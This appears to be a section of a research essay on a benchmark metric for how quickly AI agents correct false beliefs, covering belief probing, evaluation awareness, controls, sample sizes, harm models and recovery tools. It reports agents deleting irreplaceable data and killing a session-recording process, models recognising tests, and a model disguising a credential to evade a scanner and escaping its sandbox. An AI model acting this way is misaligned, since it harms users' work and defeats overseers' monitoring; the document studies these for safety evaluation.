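Written reasoning can also lag behind the model's choice. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly interrupted a small model's reasoning in a maze and made it choose a move. In 753 decisions where the text clearly settled on a move, the model's preference had almost always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that they could often read two large models' final answers from internal activity well before the text revealed them, especially on easy questions. But written changes of mind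 appeared almost only in responses where the internal activity also shifted strongly. A written reversal is therefore good evidence of an internal change, though the lack of one is only weak evidence that nothing changed. These delays fall within a single step, so they matter much less when a benchmark measures time in steps than when it measures time in tokens.

Researchers can also train a simple classifier to read a belief from a model's internal activity. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) tested this in games with hidden information and found such classifiers more accurate than the models' own answers in four of five comparisons. The method requires access to the model's internals, which most outside testers of closed models lack. Accuracy also depends on when researchers read the activity. In the maze, a classifier's accuracy in detecting whether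 a door was open fell from 100 percent before the model reasoned to 89 percent afterwards.

A correct belief also doesn't guarantee a correct action. In three cases that Okcu and colleagues describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its path but still tried to move that way.

### Asking a copy of the agent

The most direct method is to ask the agent, but asking during the live run would change its course. A question such as "Are you sure that B-40 fits?" is a hint, and both the question and the answer would stay in the agent's context. Researchers can avoid this by pausing the run, copying its context, putting the question to the copy and then deleting the copy. The original run then resumes without the question in its context. The main drawback is that the model has to process the whole context again for each question.

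Questioning a copy of the agent leaves the original run undisturbed, but the question can still influence the copy's answer. It may raise a possibility that the agent had not considered or imply that a particular answer is expected. Anthropic found that a general question such as "What's going on?" often led to a different answer from a pointed question about the real internet, and that Mythos 5 admitted possible harm about twice as often in a supposedly private note.

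In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked models in various ways whether a transcript came from a test or from real use. On two sets of test transcripts, GPT-5.4 identified a test at most 5 percent of the time when asked about the motive behind the interaction, but more than 89 percent of the time when asked about the interaction's origin. Some questions that worked well for one model did little better than chance for another.

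A benchmark should ask separate copies of the agent about its beliefs at regular intervals, for instance every ten steps, using several fixed wordings of each question, and report the range of answers. Designers should first test the questions on each model in runs where they know what the model has just read and done. The answers can help estimate when the agent recognized its false belief and explain a delay in correcting it, but they shouldn't determine when the measured time to correction ends.

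### Agents that recognise a test

An agent that suspects it is being tested might look for a trap and find the outdated table sooner than it would when working for a real school. It might also dismiss contrary evidence as part of the exercise, as Mythos 5 did. Suspicion could therefore make the measured time to correction shorter or longer than it would be in real work.

Models are good at recognising tests when asked. Li and colleagues had 12 models score how likely each transcript in a mix of test and real ones was to be a test. If one transcript of each kind is picked at random, the test has the higher score 76 to 89 percent of the time, depending on the model and counting ties as half. Within each closed model family, the newest model did best.

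Models mention that they might be in a test less often when they aren't prompted to. *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, looked at episodes with visible reasoning and found signs of suspicion in 19 percent of single-turn episodes and 6 percent of multi-turn ones. Most of the suspicious episodes came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. It behaved unsafely in 24 percent of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39 percent of the others. This doesn't establish that suspicion made it safer, since some scenarios that look more like tests may also be easier to handle.

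Such figures are only a lower bound because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, as *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) points out. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open-weight models and found almost no relationship between internal signs of recognition and what the models wrote, with correlations below 0.19. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a measurement that found internal signs of recognition on about 26 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding test, but in under 1 percent of real conversations with Claude. The problem persists in newer models. Anthropic reports significant rates of recognition in Mythos 5, not always expressed in words, and found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models.

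More realistic tests can make agents less likely to recognize that they are being tested. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly and colleagues (2026) built a harness whose runs none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real use. Designers of a benchmark for correction time should base its documents and messages on real work and, after each run, ask a copy of the agent whether the task was a test. They can then report results with and without the runs that the copies identified as tests. When Gema and colleagues excluded runs in which models mentioned a test, their main result barely changed. Models may also recognize a test without saying so, and this check can't rule that out, so designers should report the remaining uncertainty alongside the results.

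### Controls

Every scenario needs a matched version in which the belief is true. In the matched version of the classroom task, the school has older projectors, the table is right and B-40 fits. The weak signs appear less often, and the message at step 40 confirms the bracket. An agent raises a false alarm only if it cancels the right bracket or replaces it with one that doesn't fit. Opening the manual to check is not an error.

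A second control gives the same evidence to a fresh agent. This agent receives the task, the current orders and the documents, but none of the earlier reasoning. If it also misses the error, the model may be unable to understand the evidence, or the evidence may be too obscure. If the fresh agent corrects the error and the original agent doesn't, the original agent's history is the likely cause of its failure. The fresh agent should continue the task rather than answer a question about the bracket, because asking about the bracket would reveal where to look.

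An agent may also accept that the bracket is wrong but be unable to change the order. To test for this, designers can add a few runs in which they tell the agent which part is right. Wang, Leong and colleagues did something similar when they corrected household agents' beliefs by hand.

### How many runs

Suppose one agent corrects 50 percent of its errors by a deadline and another corrects 65 percent. For an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of independent episodes per agent is

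n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.50, p₂ = 0.65 and their average p = 0.575, n is about 170. With only 50 episodes per agent, the test would detect the difference about one time in three. Distinguishing 50 percent from 55 percent would take about 1,565 episodes per agent.

Repeated runs of one scenario aren't independent, because a scenario that is hard once will probably be hard again. If each scenario has k runs and the correlation between them is ρ, the number of episodes needed is multiplied by 1 + (k − 1)ρ. At a correlation of 0.3, two runs per scenario require 221 episodes from 111 scenarios, while five runs require 374 episodes from 75 scenarios. New scenarios take more effort than repeats but add more information. Gema and colleagues accounted for the correlation between runs by calculating their uncertainty from scenarios instead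 of individual transcripts.

The benchmark also needs spare runs, because in some runs the agent will check the table and never form the false belief. With 250 runs per agent, this can happen in up to 29 runs and still leave at least 221 usable episodes.

### A complete specification

The design below applies these choices to the classroom task, which would take an agent about three hours. The full benchmark would have 125 such scenarios, with different goods and misleading documents.

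| Element | Specification |
|---|---|
| Task | Equip 12 classrooms from five suppliers within a budget, in at most 300 steps |
| Planted cause | A supplier's outdated table, which the agent needs early in the task |
| False belief | Bracket B-40 fits the school's projectors |
| Onset | The first step at which the agent says that B-40 fits or adds it to an order |
| Weak signs | 10, 20 and 30 steps after onset: a product page mentioning a redesigned mount, a review complaining about misaligned holes, another school's order pairing the projector with B-42 |
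| Decisive evidence | 40 steps after onset: a message from the manufacturer that B-40 doesn't fit and B-42 does |
| Available throughout | The projector manual, which lists the right bracket |
| Correction | No open order or note relies on B-40, and enough fitting brackets are on order, for 20 steps or until the task ends |
| Main result | Share of false beliefs corrected within 60 steps of onset |
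| Belief checks | Three wordings put to separate copies every ten steps |
| Runs per agent | 250 with the false belief, 125 with the true belief, 125 with a fresh agent |

The main deadline is 20 steps after the decisive evidence appears, but corrections made before that evidence also count. If the benchmark excluded them, it would judge an agent that corrected the easy errors early by its hardest errors alone.

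The results for two agents might look like this. The numbers are invented.

| Result | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the agent formed the false belief | 230 of 250 | 226 of 250 |
| Corrected before the decisive evidence | 10% | 32% |
| Corrected within 60 steps of onset | 50% | 65% |
| Median, onset to correction | 60 steps | 48 steps |
| Median, first contrary evidence (usually the first weak sign) to correction | 50 steps | 38 steps |
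| Corrected by the end of the run | 58% | 71% |
| Declared the task complete with the error in place | 30% | 24% |
| Reached the step limit with the error in place | 12% | 5% |
| Orders sent for the wrong bracket, mean per run | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| True belief abandoned in matched runs | 4% | 18% |
| Fresh agent corrected the error within 20 steps | 91% | 93% |

The medians include the errors that the agents never corrected. If runs of the same scenario have a correlation of 0.3, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 15-point difference in the main result is about 5 to 25 points. Fresh agents corrected more than 90 percent of the errors, so both models could understand the evidence, and most of the delay came from earlier events in the run.

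Agent B corrects itself sooner, but it also abandons true beliefs more than four times as often. If 5 percent of such beliefs are false in ordinary use, then out of 1,000 beliefs, Agent B would correct seven or eight more of the 50 false ones by the deadline and wrongly abandon about 130 more of the 950 true ones. A buyer would prefer Agent B only if failing to correct a false belief did at least 17 times as much harm as abandoning a true one.

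## Time to correction as a safety metric

The case for treating time to correction as a safety metric is that a false belief tends to do more harm the longer it lasts. An agent that holds one for a hundred steps has many more chances to act on it than an agent that drops it after two. But a buyer choosing between two agents has to weigh uncorrected false beliefs against abandoned true ones.

The closest published proposal appears to be MTTR-A, the mean recovery time that Or defined for groups of agents. In Or's view, faults in such systems are inevitable, so operators should measure how quickly a system recovers. Among self-driving vehicles, for example, a two-second delay in recovering from a coordination fault could set off a chain of collisions. But MTTR-A measures time from the detection of a fault, and a metric for false beliefs has to measure from the onset of the false belief to include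 errors that the agent never notices.

Other work covers parts of the idea. *Recoverability Has a Law* (2026) proposes a general rule for how recovery depends on the cost of execution, randomness and the length of the interaction. AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms* advises operators of agent systems to set recovery time objectives. These objectives concern service failures, so they may miss an agent waiting for a reply to a misdirected message, because the service can still appear to be working.

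### Harm as a rate times a duration

If a false belief causes harm at a steady rate of c per step and lasts T steps, then

expected harm = c × E[T]

where E[T] is the mean duration, including errors that the agent never corrects. In the ten-belief example, the mean over the first 30 steps was 16.2, while the corrected errors alone had a mean of 4.8. At $10 of harm per step, a false belief costs about $162 on average, but someone who looked only at the corrected errors would estimate $48. Even $162 is a minimum, because it leaves out any harm after step 30.

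Most of this harm comes from the false beliefs that last longest. In the example, an estimated 44 percent of false beliefs outlast the 30 steps, and they account for 13.1 of the 16.2 steps, or 81 percent of the harm. If the harm per step grows in proportion to the belief's age, because the agent keeps building on it, their share rises to 94 percent. A developer would therefore prevent very little harm by speeding up corrections that already take two or three steps.

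How often an agent forms false beliefs also matters. An agent that forms one every 200 steps and holds each for 16.2 steps has an average of 0.08 false beliefs at any moment. An agent that corrects itself twice as fast but forms false beliefs three times as often has an average of 0.12, and does more harm if each step spent holding a false belief is equally harmful.

Time to correction matters more as runs get longer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report on METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. On mostly software tasks, the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months and now reaches up to 27 hours for public models. The growth rate is more certain than the level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*,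 reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, while a systematic error in the human completion times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

These are hours of human work, not agent steps, but longer tasks usually require longer runs. If the agent in the ten-belief example had 300 steps after each onset instead of 30, and made no further corrections, the mean duration would rise from 16.2 to 134 steps, while the mean for corrected errors would stay at 4.8.

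### Harm in a single step

Some errors do all their damage at once. In one run that Rahman and colleagues describe, an agent building a software project ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find. This destroyed weeks of computation, because the directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The benchmark scored the run as solved. Even if the agent had noticed its mistake at the next step, it would have been too late to recover the work.

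Rahman and colleagues checked all their runs for unsafe actions, including runs scored as solved, and found 65. None was necessary for the task, 75 percent were irreversible, and in 97 percent of cases the agent acknowledged no risk. Many came late in long runs, when agents cleared files or freed other resources to keep going. One agent killed the process recording its session. The exact number is uncertain because the two language models used to classify actions as safe or unsafe often gave different results.

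The formula therefore needs a second term:

expected harm = a + c × E[T]

where a is the harm from the first act based on the false belief. Time to correction carries no information about a, so an agent that might delete data needs backups or an approval step, however quickly it corrects itself.

Duration still matters when the irreversible act could come at any time. If an agent with a false belief has a 1 percent chance of such an act at each step, the chance of at least one within 30 steps is 14 percent in the ten-belief example. Counting only the corrected errors would give 5 percent. A benchmark should therefore report both the time to correction and the number of irreversible acts before it.

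Counting external effects takes work. A simple text search missed 77 percent of the unsafe actions that Rahman and colleagues found. Existing collections of failed runs may also contain few external effects. In 92 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, no action touched a shared or third-party system.

### Harm without a false belief

An agent can hold a correct belief and still act unsafely. One of the agents in Anthropic's incidents knew it was attacking a real company but continued. A benchmark can account for this by measuring the time until the task is in a correct state, regardless of what the agent says it believes.

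That rule doesn't help when the agent has made no factual mistake. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner detected an access credential and blocked the attempt. The model then split the credential into two disguised fragments and reassembled them when the program ran. It wrote, both in its reasoning and to the user, that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

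There was no correction to time in this case because the agent had no false belief. An agent that knowingly breaks rules could still correct its false beliefs quickly, so evaluators need to use this metric alongside tests of whether agents respect limits.

### Correction time and general capability

Stronger models complete more tasks and may also correct themselves sooner. If they do, time to correction might add little information beyond the success rate. In 2024, Richard Ren and colleagues used the term safetywashing for presenting gains in general capability as progress in safety. They argued that many safety benchmarks correlate with capability strongly enough to make this possible.

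Hu and colleagues' results give the objection some support. Across their six agents, success from a clean start had a rank correlation of 0.89 with recovery and 0.94 with awareness of the error. (A value of 1 would mean identical rankings.) Success had a somewhat weaker correlation, 0.83, with speed, as measured by mean delay before awareness. The main exception was EvoCUA-32B, which completed more tasks than two of the other agents but had the longest delay.

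These correlations are rough because they cover only six agents, and two metrics can rank agents similarly even when the gaps between agents are much larger on one metric than on the other. Kimi-K3 completed 66.9 percent of the tasks and EvoCUA-32B only 18.1 percent, but their awareness rates differed by less than 3 percentage points, perhaps partly because a stronger agent's failures come from harder tasks.

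The training results are better evidence that an agent's capability can improve without its ability to correct itself improving too. More practice on successful demonstrations improved Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's success rate but not its recovery rate. But the model recovered in only two of 571 attempts, so the test could easily have missed a small improvement. Training on repairs raised both success and recovery, so it doesn't show that correction can improve while capability stays the same.

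After the repair training, the model also did better than Kimi-K3 on runs that Kimi-K3 had failed, although Kimi-K3 completed nearly three times as many tasks from a clean start. The comparison on failed runs is unfair to Kimi-K3, because it includes only runs where Kimi-K3 had already failed.

Some overlap between time to correction and METR's time horizon is unavoidable. As *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out, the time horizon already counts an agent's own recovery during a run, so a model that corrects itself more often will tend to have a longer horizon.

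How much the objection matters depends on how the metric is used. Someone deciding how closely to supervise an agent needs to know how long its errors last, whatever the reason. A developer who presents a shorter correction time as progress in safety should also show that the agent corrects its errors faster than other agents with the same success rate.

### Constant doubt and quick apologies

An agent could shorten its time to correction by doubting everything, but the matched runs with true beliefs would show it doubting those too. *The Ineliminable Anchor* likewise recommends that evaluations of self-correction record correct answers changed to wrong ones as well as errors corrected. Apologising after every step would not shorten the time, because an apology does not stop the clock.

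A single score can combine the two counts by multiplying the share of true beliefs kept by the share of false beliefs corrected by the deadline. This follows the reward that Rahman and colleagues used to train Scout. An agent that abandoned all its true beliefs would score zero.

But the product can rank agents badly. In the classroom example, Agent A would score 0.50 × 0.96 = 0.48 and Agent B would score 0.65 × 0.82 = 0.53. Yet at realistic error rates, Agent B is the better choice only if an uncorrected false belief does at least 17 times as much harm as an abandoned true one. The product gives both rates equal weight even though true beliefs are far more common. It is better to report the two rates separately and let users judge how much harm each kind of error does.

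Developers could also game the starting point. If the clock starts when an agent states a false belief, training against the metric might teach the agent to state fewer beliefs. Also starting the clock when the agent acts on a false belief limits this problem, because adding the wrong bracket to an order then counts even if the agent writes nothing about it.

### Why noticing an error doesn't undo it

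An agent can revise its own beliefs in one step, but the effects of its actions may already be in files, databases or other people's work. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes an agent that accidentally triggers a browser exploit during a software update, which adds the computer to a network of hijacked machines. The agent's task then changes to choosing a safe state and working out how to reach it.

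Some effects last even after a quick correction. After receiving conflicting instructions about where to post a result, the OpenAI model in the credential case also got around its sandbox to post it on a public code repository. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen it and used the method in their own work.

Retrying or restoring an agent can create further problems. Ordinary programs often label each request so a server can recognise and ignore a duplicate. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent's model writes the request afresh each time, so a retry may not match the original. An agent restored from a saved state may repeat a payment it has already made.

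*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves an agent's files and context every time the model makes a decision. When the agent concludes that it is stuck, it chooses an earlier point and writes a note on what it has learned. The system then restores the files and context from that point, adds the note and lets the agent continue.

In one task, an agent ran a program with the wrong setting and overwrote six test files it was supposed to preserve. With AgentRewind, it returned to the point just before the mistake, kept the repairs it had already finished, and completed the task. Without rewinding, another agent that made the same mistake tried to recreate the files, but their contents didn't match the originals.

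Zhuang and colleagues also started both methods from copies of the same 50 failed runs. Agents recovered in 30 percent of cases with AgentRewind and 8 percent without it. On the full benchmark of 82 engineering tasks, they tested which parts of the system mattered, using GPT-5.4:

| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No rewinding | 62.2% |
| Restores files and context, adds a note | 87.8% |
| Leaves the files unchanged | 43.9% |
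| Leaves the context unchanged | 65.9% |
| Adds no note | 51.2% |

Agents did worse when the system restored their context but left the damaged files in place than when they couldn't rewind at all. Pakhomov and colleagues found a similar effect when they rewrote an agent's history but not the data it described. In both experiments, the agent's record no longer matched the actual files or data.

Agents in the benchmark received feedback after each submission on which requirement they had failed to meet, so the gains don't show that agents would rewind at the right time without such help. AgentRewind restores only files in the agent's workspace, so it can't withdraw a message or reverse a change in an outside service.

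Reports from real use suggest that recovery is often incomplete. *Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) reviews public evidence on 50 agent harnesses, runtimes and research systems. It includes 128 reports of a recovery mechanism in real use, at most one for each mechanism in each system. The run recovered fully in 19 of these, partly in 54 and not at all in 45, and the outcome was unclear in the other 10.

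| Mechanism | Reports | Full recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Resuming from a saved state | 27 | 1 |
| Rolling back the agent's changes | 15 | 1 |
| Human approval or interruption | 22 | 7 |
| Logs used to diagnose and repair the run | 25 | 7 |

In one case, a user of the coding agent Aider ran its undo command to remove a bad edit and also lost their own unsaved changes. In another, undoing a main agent's edits did not undo its sub-agents' edits.

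These figures aren't failure rates, because for 98 of the 128 reports the only evidence from users was in GitHub issues, which people usually file when something goes wrong. Language models did the initial coding, although Hapuarachchi checked every final label. The review's clearest finding is that none of the 38 harnesses and runtimes in practical use could compensate for effects an agent had already had on an outside system, for instance by cancelling an order. Three of the 12 research systems had tested such a feature.

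### Check intervals, permissions and release

A supervisor could use correction times to decide how often to check an agent. Let C be the cost of a check, h the harm per step from a false belief, and n the number of new false beliefs per step that the agent won't correct before the next check. If each check finds and fixes every such belief, a belief lasts on average half the interval k between checks. The total cost per step is then

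C / k + n × h × k / 2

and the interval with the lowest cost is

k = √(2C / (n × h))

Suppose a check costs $5, a false belief does $1 of harm per step, and the agent forms one every 200 steps. If 44 percent of these beliefs last, as in the ten-belief example, the supervisor should check about every 68 steps. If the agent improved until only 22 percent lasted, the best interval would be about 96 steps. Real checks miss some errors, and if each check had only a 50 percent chance of finding a given error, the best interval in the 44 percent case would fall from 68 steps to about 39.

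Duan and colleagues found that many errors need no intervention, so the calculation leaves out errors that the agent soon fixes itself. Periodic checks come too late for harm that happens in a single step, so the supervisor has to approve the action beforehand.

Correction times could also help set permissions. A harness might hold an outgoing message while the agent continues to work, so that the agent can cancel it. In the ten-belief example, a delay of 5 steps would give the agent time to correct 42 percent of its false beliefs before the message left. A delay of 12 steps would raise this to 56 percent, and waiting until step 30 would add nothing more. The delay wouldn't help with errors that only the recipient's reply could reveal.

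When deciding whether to release a new agent, a developer could compare it with its predecessor on the same scenarios and look at each kind of error separately. An overall average could hide a serious weakness. Claude Opus 5, for example, did very well in one of Anthropic's replays and badly in another.

It is unclear whether any laboratory or regulator routinely reports time to correction. OpenAI's account of its long-running model describes a closely related case. After the model behaved in ways that earlier evaluations hadn't caught, OpenAI paused internal access and built a monitor that reads the whole run and can pause the run for the user to inspect. In replays of earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low-severity.

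The account doesn't include the time between the start of a problem and the pause. A developer with such a monitor could record the time of each pause, but would still need to determine when the problem began, which language models can't yet do reliably.
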